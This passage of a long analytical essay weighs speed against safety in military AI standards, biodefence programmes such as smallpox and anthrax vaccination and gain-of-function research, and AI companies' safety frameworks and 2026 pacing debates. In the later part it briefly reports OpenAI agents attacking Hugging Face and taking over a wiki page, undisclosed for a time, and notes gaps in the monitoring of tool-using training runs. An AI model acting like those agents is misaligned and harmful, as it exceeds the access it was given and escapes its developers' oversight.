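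Khlaaf and West, writing nine months before the memorandum, object that this kind of haste lowers safety limits the armed forces already had. Military engineers have traditionally had to set an acceptable level of risk for a particular system in a particular setting, then produce evidence that the system meets it. On one common four-level scale, the least demanding level allows a safety function to fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and the strictest allows less than one failure in 10,000. AI developers have instead offered general tests of what a model can do. Khlaaf and West compare this to certifying an aircraft without specifying its type or the conditions it will fly in.

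Khlaaf and West argue that "imperfect alignment" is not the main risk, because a system can pursue the goal its makers intended and still misidentify a target. This is a strong objection to using AI models in combat without specific tests, but it does not show how often the models fail. Khlaaf and West also reject average human performance as a safety standard. That is reasonable for setting a limit, but a commander choosing between a model and an exhausted analyst still needs to know which makes more mistakes.

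The limits they want to keep are easier to remove than it may seem. The US military's main safety standard, MIL-STD-882, requires engineers to eliminate hazards where possible and reduce the rest to an acceptable level. Because it is a departmental standard and not a law, Hegseth's Barrier Removal Board appears able to waive it.

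## Vaccines and pathogen research in defence against biological attack

A vaccine can injure people even if the attack it guards against never comes, and a laboratory studying a germ for defence can accidentally release it. These risks fall mainly on a country's own soldiers and health workers, and on people who live near its laboratories. Any estimate of the benefit depends on a guess about what an enemy has and intends to do with it.

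### Smallpox vaccination in 2002 and 2003

Smallpox killed about three in ten people who caught it until a worldwide vaccination campaign wiped it out. In 2002 American officials feared that Iraq had kept some of the virus. An intelligence estimate that October, which was wrong about most of Iraq's weapons, put the chances at even.

President Bush's programme, announced in December, made vaccination compulsory for about 500,000 military personnel. Its first phase also sought about 500,000 volunteers from hospitals and health departments, with as many as 10 million other health and emergency workers to follow. *Mass Smallpox Vaccination and Cardiac Deaths, New York City, 1947* (Thorpe, Mostashari and colleagues, 2004) reports that by April 2003 the armed forces had vaccinated 365,000 people but only 29,584 civilians had come forward. The civilian total for the year was 37,901, less than 8%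 of the first-phase target.

Doctors knew that the vaccine, which contained a live virus, could occasionally kill, but they had not expected heart trouble. By late March 2003, seven vaccinated people had suffered heart attacks, three of them fatal. Thorpe and colleagues examined death certificates from 1947, when New York City vaccinated more than six million people during a real outbreak, and found no increase in cardiac deaths, so the 2003 heart attacks may have been coincidences.

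The vaccine caused inflammation of the heart in 55 of every 100,000 vaccinated civilians, or about 21 people, according to *Concerns over cardiovascular manifestations associated with monkeypox immunization*. None died, but 43% went to hospital. *A Prospective Study of the Incidence of Myocarditis/Pericarditis* reports 16.1 diagnosed cases per 100,000 soldiers vaccinated for the first time, about 7.5 times the normal rate. These figures depend on patients reporting their symptoms, so they probably miss many cases. One study of healthy adults given a newer version of the vaccine estimated a rate of about 570 per 100,000, with a wide margin of error.

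Whether these risks were worth taking depended on the chance of an attack. Samuel Bozzette and colleagues estimated in the New England Journal of Medicine in January 2003 that vaccinating the country's health workers would kill 25 people, and that vaccinating the public would kill 482. Vaccinating health workers would save lives on balance if the chance of a smallpox attack on a building was above 22%, or that of a large airport attack above 0.2%. For the public, the chance had to be much higher. On the eve of a war with Iraq, 0.2% seemed plausible, so the claim that waiting was more dangerous than vaccinating was defensible for health workers, but weak for everybody else. In August 2003 a panel of experts opposed offering the vaccine to the general public, as HealthDay's *Panel: Don't Give Public Smallpox Vaccination* (2003) reported.

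Vaccinating most people only after an attack was also a safer option. The smallpox vaccine usually prevents the disease, or makes it milder, if people receive it within about three days of exposure, and Bush said that the government already had enough for the whole population. Charles Schable, who worked on bioterrorism at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), later said in Relias Media's *IOM: CDC never made a case for smallpox vaccine* that there would be several days to respond to an attack. Some people still had to be immune beforehand so that they could treat the first patients and vaccinate others. In June 2002 the government's vaccine advisers thought that perhaps 20,000 would be enough, but they raised the figure to about 500,000 in October. The programme fell far short of its target but still vaccinated nearly twice as many civilians as the advisers had first proposed.

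The panel that had opposed vaccinating the public belonged to the Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health. In its final review, *The Smallpox Vaccination Program* (2005), the panel blamed some of the programme's troubles on haste. Vaccination began before there was a plan to compensate people it injured, and Congress did not pass one until April 2003. By the government's own account, there was no crisis to justify the rush. Officials never fully explained why so many people needed the vaccine, and many health workers refused to accept a known risk to avoid an unknown one. Nobody measured afterwards how well prepared the country was. The panel did not judge whether Bush had been right to order vaccination.

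### Compulsory anthrax vaccination

The armed forces could order people to be vaccinated. In 1998 the Pentagon began giving troops a vaccine against anthrax, which Iraq had admitted turning into a weapon. More than 1.3 million people had received it by 2005. Hundreds refused, and the armed forces punished or forced out some of them, according to *Judge OKs optional anthrax shots for troops*, published by CIDRAP, an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota.

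American law requires the armed forces to get a soldier's consent before giving a drug for a use that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has not approved, unless the president waives the rule. The FDA had licensed the anthrax vaccine in 1970, but in December 2003 Judge Emmet Sullivan (2003) found in *John Doe #1 v. Rumsfeld* that the FDA had never specifically approved it for inhaled anthrax, the form a weapon would cause. He stopped compulsory vaccination. Within days the FDA declared the vaccine safe and effective for that purpose. Sullivan lifted his order in January, though he called the FDA's timing "arguably highly suspicious" in *Doe v. Rumsfeld* (2004). In October 2004 he stopped compulsory vaccination again, because the FDA had not given the public a proper chance to comment. The FDA corrected this and approved the vaccine again in December 2005. The appeals court, the D.C. Circuit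 (2006), confirmed that this approval had ended the ban. The Pentagon then resumed compulsory vaccination for troops in high-risk areas.

In Relias Media's *Anthrax vaccination policy dropped after court ruling*, the Pentagon rightly said that the judge had ruled on procedure and had not questioned the vaccine's safety. The ruling therefore doesn't show that vaccination did more harm than good, and the Institute of Medicine had reviewed the evidence in 2002 and found the vaccine effective and acceptably safe. But the FDA had received an expert panel's report on the vaccine 18 years before it acted, so it had plenty of time to settle the question before anyone ordered troops to take it. Voluntary vaccination was a less satisfactory alternative, because only about half of the troops offered the vaccine accepted it.

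### The anthrax letters

In September and October 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Koblentz (2010), in *Biosecurity Reconsidered*, counts the letters, the September 11 attacks and the approach of war with Iraq among the events that put man-made disease on the international security agenda.

The FBI spent years investigating Steven Hatfill, a former army scientist, and the government later paid him a settlement worth $5.8 million. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked for many years on anthrax vaccines at the army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick, Maryland. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him. In February 2010 the Justice Department and the FBI closed the case, concluding that he had sent the anthrax letters and acted alone. Prosecutors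 suggested that he had hoped to rescue his vaccine work.

A committee of the National Academies reviewed the scientific evidence at the FBI's request and reported in 2011. It agreed that the spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in a flask that Ivins kept. But it thought the FBI had overstated this link, and that the science alone could not prove where the spores came from. The committee did not assess the rest of the evidence, such as Ivins's unexplained late nights in the laboratory, and no court ever heard the case. If the FBI is right, a researcher in the American biodefence programme carried out the attack that did most to expand it.

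### More laboratories and nobody in charge of them

Federal spending on civilian biodefence was $414 million at the time of the 2001 anthrax letters. *Biological Threat Assessment* (Tucker, 2004) reports that the Bush administration requested about $7.6 billion for 2005. Much of the money went to research on dangerous pathogens, which requires sealed laboratories. The number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office (GAO) found that no federal agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed or for assessing their combined risk. Nobody knew the total number, because only laboratories that handled certain listed pathogens had to register.

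More people handling germs means more chances for accidents. In 2006 a researcher at Texas A&M University was infected in a biodefence laboratory. The university broke the law by not reporting the infection to the CDC, and later paid a $1 million fine. In 2015 the Pentagon discovered that an army facility in Utah had been sending out live anthrax that it believed was dead. Nobody is known to have fallen ill, but samples had gone to nearly 200 laboratories over more than ten years. Many of these laboratories used them to develop or test detectors.

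These accidents did little harm, so they don't show that the expansion was a mistake. Critics argue more persuasively that much of the protection did not require the expansion. A letter in The New York Times (2008), published two weeks after Ivins's death, recommended fewer laboratories and more work on tests, vaccines and treatments that could each work against several germs. Most of that work doesn't require live deadly germs until the final stages.

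### Research that imitates an attacker

Some of the new research aimed to find out what an attacker could do, which sometimes meant making a weapon. Supporters of this kind of threat assessment argue that hostile scientists will invent new weapons anyway, and that defenders who wait until one appears will have no remedy ready.

A week before the September 11 attacks, The New York Times revealed three secret American projects of this kind. In one, a CIA contractor had rebuilt a Soviet bomblet designed to spread germs. The Bush administration said that all three projects were defensive and therefore legal. Several international lawyers disagreed about the bomblet, because the Biological Weapons Convention allows work on germs for defensive purposes but bans weapons for delivering them, whatever the purpose. Tucker writes that if Iran had secretly done the same, Washington would almost certainly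 have accused it of breaking the treaty.

The dispute grew in 2004, when the Department of Homeland Security was setting up a new centre for such research at Fort Detrick. The centre's deputy director, George Korch, described the planned work in a talk to a pest management workshop, and his slides appeared online. In *Biodefense crossing the line*, Milton Leitenberg, James Leonard and Richard Spertzel wrote that some of the tasks, taken together, might amount to developing weapons under the name of threat assessment, and that other countries would certainly see them that way. Their criticism was hard to dismiss because Leonard had led the American delegation that negotiated the convention, and Spertzel had worked at the army's biodefence laboratory and then looked for Iraq's biological weapons as a UN inspector.

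Tucker also had practical objections. The terrorist efforts he knew of were crude, so the research prepared for attackers who did not yet exist. Scientists trying to predict an enemy's next invention tend to imagine what they would do themselves. And an insider can smuggle anything they create out of the lab, a danger Tucker illustrated with the anthrax letters four years before the public heard of Ivins.

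Defenders of the research had a reasonable answer to part of this. In *Biological threat characterization research*, Petro and Carus (2005) called it a critical part of national biodefence because it helps governments decide which threats to prepare for, and accepted that it would need strict rules to stay legal. Colonel Gerald Parker, who directed the department's threat analysis programme, said that its scientists would not make germs more dangerous merely to see what was possible, but might have to examine such a germ if reliable information indicated that somebody else had already made it. Parker's rule requires evidence of the threat before anyone takes the risk, which is much better than acting because an enemy might do something.

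Outsiders could not tell whether the department kept to the rule. Over 95% of the centre's staff would eventually need top secret clearance, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Biodefense Analysis and Countermeasures Center* (2007). Department officials checked before each project started that it complied with the treaty, but critics wanted outside reviewers. A foreign government had little reason to trust an internal check, since Biopreparat's new recruits had also been told that their work was defensive.

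### The dispute over enhanced pathogens

In 2011 two teams announced that they had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Ron Fouchier led one team in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other in Wisconsin. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it did not spread easily between people.

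Supporters of the experiments argued that nature might produce such a virus at any time and that terrorists might try to, so scientists should learn to recognise the danger signs and prepare vaccines. The natural threat certainly exists whatever laboratories do. But an altered virus may be one that nature would never have produced, and supporters still had to show that making it led to better warnings or vaccines. If terrorists were trying to make such a virus, publishing the results could also help them. In December 2011 a government advisory board asked the journals to leave out the details. It dropped that request in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, and the journals had published both in full by June.

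The main objection to such work became the risk of accidents. In 2014 Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each year of it in one laboratory carried between a 1 in 10,000 and a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a pandemic. That implied an expected 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory per year. Fouchier replied that his laboratory's precautions made the risk millions of times smaller. The estimates were so far apart that neither side could establish how great the risk was. Lipsitch also argued, with Alison Galvani, that safer research could provide many of the same benefits without creating a new and dangerous virus.

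American policy changed repeatedly.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| March 2012 | Federal agencies must review research on 15 germs and toxins that somebody could misuse |
| February 2013 | The health department adds a special review for proposals to make H5N1 more transmissible |
| September 2014 | Universities and other research institutions must set up their own reviews |
| October 2014 | The White House pauses funding for experiments that could make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
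| December 2017 | NIH lifts the pause, and a health department panel reviews proposals before funding |
| May 2024 | The White House issues a broader policy, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | President Trump orders a halt to "dangerous gain-of-function" research and asks for a new policy within 120 days |
| July 2026 | The new policy bans federal funding for such research |

Gain-of-function research gives a germ new abilities. Reason (2025) reported that when Trump signed the 2025 order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya rejected the claim that dangerous research of this kind protects anyone from pandemics and said that an accident might start one. The government missed its own deadline for the new rules by more than ten months.

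The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 policies. It covers all germs, while earlier policies covered only some. It prohibits federal funding for research likely to have any of seven results, such as easier spread or resistance to treatment, if this could seriously harm society. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for life sciences for up to five years. An independent body must review borderline proposals, normally within 90 days. The review is still required in a declared emergency or when the work is critical to national security, but agencies can then ask the body to decide within 30 days.

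Critics fear that the ban will stop useful work. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, reports that Lipsitch, who had long wanted tighter rules, thinks vague wording could make the policy either too lax or too strict. It adds that about half of the 40 projects paused since 2025 concern tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. The American Society for Microbiology told CIDRAP that the policy would make it harder to respond to outbreaks, and its strategy chief, Allen Segal, would rather spend money on safer facilities and training. Years earlier, the microbiologist Arturo Casadevall had warned that harsh rules adopted after an accident would cripple American research and give other countries an advantage.

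Projects already under suspicion remain paused until NIH publishes detailed instructions, which were due in mid-November 2026, according to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026).

### COVID-19 vaccines in the United States and Russia

In 2020 COVID-19 was killing thousands of people a day, and people would keep dying while vaccines were in trials. Governments could save time by skipping the trials or by doing other work during them.

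The United States chose the second course. Operation Warp Speed, launched in May 2020, paid companies to prepare factories and make doses before anyone knew whether their vaccines worked. This was concurrency, but with much less at risk than in a fighter programme. If a vaccine failed its trial, the government could throw the doses away and lose only money. Trials that began in late July enrolled about 30,000 volunteers for Moderna's vaccine and about 44,000 for Pfizer's. In October the FDA insisted on about two months of safety data after the final dose, despite objections from the White House. Both vaccines were about 95% effective at preventing illness. The FDA authorised Pfizer's on 11 December and Moderna's a week later.

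The haste had some drawbacks. A contractor's factory in Baltimore contaminated up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine in early 2021. The government had hoped for 300 million doses by January, but the companies had released only about 64 million by the end of that month.

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, after testing it on 76 people and before its large trial had begun. Officials presented this as a victory in a race and named the vaccine after the first satellite. But Russia could not yet make many doses. It vaccinated small numbers of people in the autumn and started mass vaccination, in Moscow, only on 5 December. The United States started nine days later, on 14 December, although its first approval had come four months after Russia's.

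The vaccine seems to have worked well. Interim trial results in February 2021 put its effectiveness at 91.6%, though some outside scientists questioned the data. But in a poll early that year, 62% of Russians said they were unwilling to take it, and by the end of June about one in six had received a dose of any COVID-19 vaccine, compared with more than half of Americans. The early approval probably added to this reluctance, but many Russians already distrusted vaccines and their government.

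Roughly 150,000 Americans died of COVID-19 between the start of the large vaccine trials and the first authorisation. Skipping the trials would have saved few of them, because factories were still making the first doses, and the first American shipment contained only about three million. The last weeks of the wait are harder to justify. Doses were ready when Pfizer applied to the FDA on 20 November. The FDA re-analysed the raw data, which most regulators do not do, and held a public meeting before it decided. Britain's regulator, which also had the results of the large trial, authorised the same vaccine on 2 December, nine days before the FDA.

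## AI companies' safety commitments and their competitors

Vaccine makers had to satisfy a regulator before selling a dose, but AI companies have mostly written their own safety rules and can rewrite any they find too burdensome. The industry calls these documents frontier safety frameworks. Each one lists abilities that would make a model dangerous, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and explains how the company will test for them and what safeguards it will add before going further. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published one.

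OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of AI ability: biology and chemistry, hacking, and improving AI itself. It is meant to prevent disasters that would kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of the three needs safeguards before release. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs them during development, and OpenAI promises to halt development until it has specified them. An internal advisory group reviews the evidence, but the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision and can overrule the group.

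### What each company promises if a competitor is careless

OpenAI added a clause about competitors to its safety policy in April 2025. If another developer builds or releases a model with High or Critical abilities and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards" it requires. It would first have to confirm rigorously that this had happened, and would also have to judge that the change did not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly, and keep its own safeguards "more protective than the other AI developer". According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would release nothing above "medium risk", and the new policy divided safety experts.

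Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company considers what other public models can do as an ordinary part of judging whether the remaining risk of misuse is acceptable. If those models are as capable as Google's and have few safeguards, Google reasons, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low". The passage does not require Google to announce when it relies on this reasoning, or to stay more careful than the developers of those models. Google adds that some safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection".

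This reasoning works fairly well for misuse, because a criminal whom one model refuses can turn to another, but badly for loss of control, because a second model that might act against its makers' wishes adds to the danger. Google counts competitors' weak safeguards in favour of release only where the risk is misuse. OpenAI's clause also covers models that can improve AI, though its condition about overall risk should rule out most such cases. Even for misuse, if companies measure themselves against the weakest safeguards on the market, the least careful developer sets the standard for everybody.

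Anthropic went further and withdrew a promise in February 2026. Its original 2023 policy, which PC Gamer quotes, had required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety measures could not keep up. The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, the company plans to keep its present safeguards against chemical and biological misuse. It says of the stricter industry-wide recommendations, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

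Anthropic still promises to delay if it has clear evidence of a significant lead, or strong evidence that every close competitor has contained the risk of catastrophe. Both promises apply only to models that could take over, or dramatically speed up, research in fields such as AI. If a competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but may not delay. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, but it does not promise to delay when a close competitor is careless, which is the situation the argument is about.

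| | Normal rule | Effect of competitors | Known use |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safeguards before release, or during development at the Critical level | May relax them if a competitor is confirmed to be careless | None known |
| Google | Remaining risk must be acceptable | Similar models with few safeguards make release easier to justify | None known, though outsiders might not be able to tell |
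| Anthropic | Keeps present safeguards, with no promise to meet its own industry-wide recommendations | Promises to delay if it is clearly ahead or all close competitors are careful | No delay known under these promises |

OpenAI may relax its commitments only if it has proof that a competitor is careless. Anthropic's promise to delay applies only if it has proof that competitors are behind or careful, and it admits that it will often lack this information. When neither company knows what its competitors are doing, OpenAI's commitments therefore still apply but Anthropic's promise to delay does not, so Anthropic has made the weaker commitment on this point, although it is better known for caution.

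Anthropic's reason was that if it paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Semafor reported that one executive saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", and Firstpost quotes a company statement that cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. Yet Anthropic concedes in the policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of a forecast. It would have been safer to keep the pledge and add an exception like OpenAI's, which takes effect only on evidence. In Anthropic's favour, a pledge that a company expects to break has little value, and the new policy requires public reports on risk, some with outside review.

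### Has competition shortened testing?

Companies' own documents show that testing has changed, but they seldom show that competitors were the reason. In October 2024 Anthropic began requiring a full retest of a model after six months of accumulated improvements, instead of three. It said the shorter interval had left its teams too little time to test thoroughly and improve their methods. In 2025 OpenAI said that more frequent releases, which it attributed to technical advances, called for automated tests with occasional deeper checks. It also gave safety drills lower priority. Both companies' explanations are plausible, and neither change proves that testing got worse, but a company in a hurry might have made the same changes.

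Press accounts make stronger claims that are harder to check. The Decoder mentions reports from early 2025, based largely on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. The reports may well be right, but an outsider cannot tell from them whether OpenAI skipped useful tests or ran them faster.

The incidents of 2026 do not settle the matter either. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI explained that it had reserved its closest monitoring for the work it considered riskiest and had not monitored every training run in which models used tools, but it did not blame haste. It was slow to tell the public about the attack, and four weeks after revealing it had still not published a full technical account. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had also failed to disclose that another group of its agents had taken over a page of a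 German wiki. These accounts do not link OpenAI's silence to competitors.

The best documentary evidence that rivalry weakens safeguards is therefore Anthropic's decision of February 2026, because the company itself named competition as a reason.

### The case for staying in the race

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives the fullest version of the companies' case in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that a careful company at the frontier can make the whole industry safer through what he calls a "Race to the Top". It publishes safety methods that others can adopt, and its reputation attracts researchers. When researchers turn down other companies to join Anthropic, Amodei asks them to tell those companies which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. After a few such explanations, he says, the other companies become much more interested in those practices.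 He argues that a company that drops out loses this influence and the powerful models it needs for safety research, and that lawmakers have less reason to listen to it.

Anthropic has had some influence on its competitors and on the law. OpenAI notes in its 2025 framework that its reports on models' abilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei says Anthropic helped pass AI safety laws in California, New York and Illinois. He also asks for mandatory outside testing and government power to block unsafe releases, which would bind Anthropic too.

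But OpenAI also credits Meta's framework with helping to shape its criteria for which dangers to track, and Meta was not the leading developer at the time. A company can evidently influence safety practice without leading, and Amodei accepts that his strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind. He also acknowledges the main drawback, that "being ahead also accelerates the field". His account of the job candidates comes from memory, and nobody has compared it with what the other companies say.

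Every company can make this argument. If three companies each believe they are the most careful, at least two are wrong, and all three keep racing. Being ahead brings more influence, so the same reasoning can also justify each decision to speed up. For the argument to be more than an excuse, a company would have to show how much safer the world would be if it won than if its closest competitor did, and say in advance what would make it stop. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, which leaves the judgement to Anthropic.

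The companies' actions are better evidence than their statements about themselves. Anthropic gave up sales when it withheld Claude Mythos Preview. But it released Claude Fable 5 only eighteen days after admitting that no company's safeguards were strong enough, which is a short interval for a company that justifies staying in the race by its own caution.

### A letter, a pause and an essay

On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI revealed the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading companies published an open letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. Pacing means slowing AI capability research so that safety work can keep up. Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, put the number of signers at 1,324, among them OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter.

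The signers wrote that each company and country is under intense pressure "not to unilaterally slow". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the technical and governance tools needed for pacing. Mowshowitz points out that they wanted to prepare for a slowdown and did not ask for one yet. The signers accept that rivals are pressing ahead but reject the independence claim, because they assume that those rivals would slow down under an agreement they could trust.

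The US government had already placed export controls on Anthropic's models, and Fortune (2026) reports that officials' concerns had also made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6. The companies were therefore not quite as free to race as they sometimes implied.

OpenAI then slowed down unilaterally. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 18 August, attributed the decision to the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI had stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. New monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI said the stricter security had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused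 AI training for two weeks*, called it the first time the company had paused any development because of safety concerns.

OpenAI's pause counts against the idea that no company can slow down alone. OpenAI did not wait for a competitor to do the same, and did not use its own clause to avoid the delay. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, usually an advocate of speed, had already conceded that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). But the case is limited, because the pause was short and followed an embarrassing failure in OpenAI's own systems. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* stresses that it was not a freeze, and some training and testing of Astra continued under the new controls. Whether OpenAI fully kept its promise to halt development at the Critical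 level therefore depends on how good those controls were, which outsiders could not judge.

In September, the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to pace development together (New York State Assembly, 2026). Days later, Amodei (2026) made the most prominent call to slow down, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and wrote that two things had convinced him. The first was that AI was now speeding up the development of better AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI, for instance, reported that its research staff used 3.1 days of AI agents' work for every day of human work. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents could take over much of the internet's infrastructure and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

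He thought a pause would have been pointless in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much about alignment from them. He argued that an extra year or two before models reach critical abilities could now greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps.

1. Each company gives outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its promises.
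2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, with government help where competition law would otherwise stand in the way.
3. Democratic governments seek agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed only to the first. Elon Musk said Amodei was right, and Altman also responded favourably. Three competing chief executives had now said publicly that they would prefer a slower race, so none could easily keep claiming that the others would never slow down. They gave up nothing by saying this, however, and the US and Chinese governments both dismissed the idea.

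### Who would gain from a slowdown

Critics pointed out that Anthropic was doing well commercially when it asked everyone to slow down. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepted that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous, but objected to letting the company that was winning it write the rules for its own industry. Anthropic had made a profit for two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public, while telling investors that its potential market was worth $30 trillion. Amodei had written that coordinated pacing would give companies time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage".

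Whether a slowdown would protect the leaders depends on its design. If every company had to slow down by the same proportion, the leader would keep its place. A limit on only the most capable models would hurt the leaders most, because smaller companies could catch up. Expensive audits could instead protect the leaders, and Anthropic's policy recommends sparing smaller developers unnecessary paperwork. A company's financial interest in a rule is a good reason to have somebody else draft and enforce it, which was Karpf's main point, but that interest doesn't make the rule wrong.

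### Audits without a speed limit

On 29 September, six companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine) reports that the White House was considering making it binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The Accord set no limit on how fast anyone could develop AI.

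The Accord's audits could still be useful, because a company is more likely to hold back if it can verify that its competitors are doing so too. But auditors can only check whether a company follows its own rules. If those rules depend on what competitors do, a company could pass its audit with weaker safeguards than it had the year before.

Some of the companies' own researchers had wanted more than audits. According to Forlini, Pachocki told reporters in August that it was important to start building tools to coordinate pacing "across labs and across countries". Jacob Coxon, a leading Anthropic researcher, resigned shortly before Amodei's September essay. TechRadar's *Pacing The Frontier* reports that he told the BBC that without a slowdown there was "a strong chance that we could all die in the immediate future". His warning shows how worried he was, but it is not evidence of how dangerous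 the models were.

On 30 November Amodei published his second essay, which calls for a law with a speed limit on the use of AI to improve AI. He also announced two steps that Anthropic would take alone. After training a model that advances the frontier, it would wait 14 days before using it in research to make future models more capable. It had also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. The delay is hard to reconcile with the company's reasoning in February, when it said it could not commit to slowing down alone. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, which suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors, though one morning's trading is weak evidence.

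Anthropic's 14-day wait is much less impressive. Parekh notes that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls the offer inadequate and supposes that six more generations of models might come between the start of full recursive self-improvement and dangerously capable AI. On that assumption, Anthropic's waits would total 84 days, and those in the proposed law 360 to 540. Only the law would come close to the extra year or two that Amodei said was needed. The actual delay would probably be shorter in both cases, because the company can continue the same research with its older models during each wait.

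## The United States, China and the case against slowing AI

A limit on the pace of AI development that American companies agree on, or that Congress imposes, does not bind developers in China. Many American officials and executives think that is reason enough to reject one.

### The case in its supporters' words

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published an influential version of the argument in June 2024. He expected AI systems to help build better ones until they reached superintelligence, an ability far beyond that of humans, and feared that a dictatorship with such a system could make its rule permanent. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes his reason for wanting the United States to compete fiercely: "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". If the systems proved hard to control, the country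 could "cash in" part of its lead by doing extra work on alignment. It could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei called the idea of stopping or substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable". If every company in the democracies slowed down, he wrote, authoritarian countries "would simply keep going", because AI is so valuable and nobody could enforce a limit on them. He worried most about the Chinese Communist Party, which he thought could use AI for total surveillance at home and domination abroad. Since each generation of AI can help design the next, whoever leads in AI might pull so far ahead that nobody could catch up.

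Politicians made the case more bluntly in September, after Amodei had changed his mind and asked the industry to slow down. House Speaker Mike Johnson said a moratorium would cost the United States its competitive edge over China and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said AI labs should answer for what they create, but that it was important to stay ahead of China. Qi (2026) relays both remarks from Reuters in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in China's state-run Global Times. President Trump said, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!"

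Companies had used similar language for some time. OpenAI told the US government in 2025 that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", as Abiri notes. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) called it essential for the United States and its allies to stay ahead, and warned that they had little time left to set the terms of the competition.

The case against slowing AI is strongest if a defeat would be irreversible. The scientists who opposed a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb in 1949 thought America's atomic bombs would protect the country even if the Russians got the new weapon first. Amodei is not sure that nuclear weapons would deter a country with far better AI, which might locate missile submarines or disable the satellites that detect launches. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, thinks countermeasures could defeat such attempts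 even by a superintelligent system.

Supporters disagree about what the lead is for. Aschenbrenner and Amodei wanted to use part of it to work on safety, whereas Johnson's version of the argument leaves that choice to the companies. The lead cannot make AI safer if nobody intends to use it for that work.

### How far Chinese models trail

The figures below come from *Are We Ready for a 'DeepSeek for Bioweapons'?* (Adler, 2025), *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now* (The Decoder), *China leads US in everyday AI apps but firms are overvalued* (Qi, Shen), and Anthropic's tests of hacking ability.

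| Date | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | DeepSeek's reasoning model with OpenAI's o1 | Roughly equal, four months after OpenAI previewed o1 |
| January 2026 | Odds that a Chinese company overtakes OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years, according to Justin Lin of Alibaba | Below 20% |
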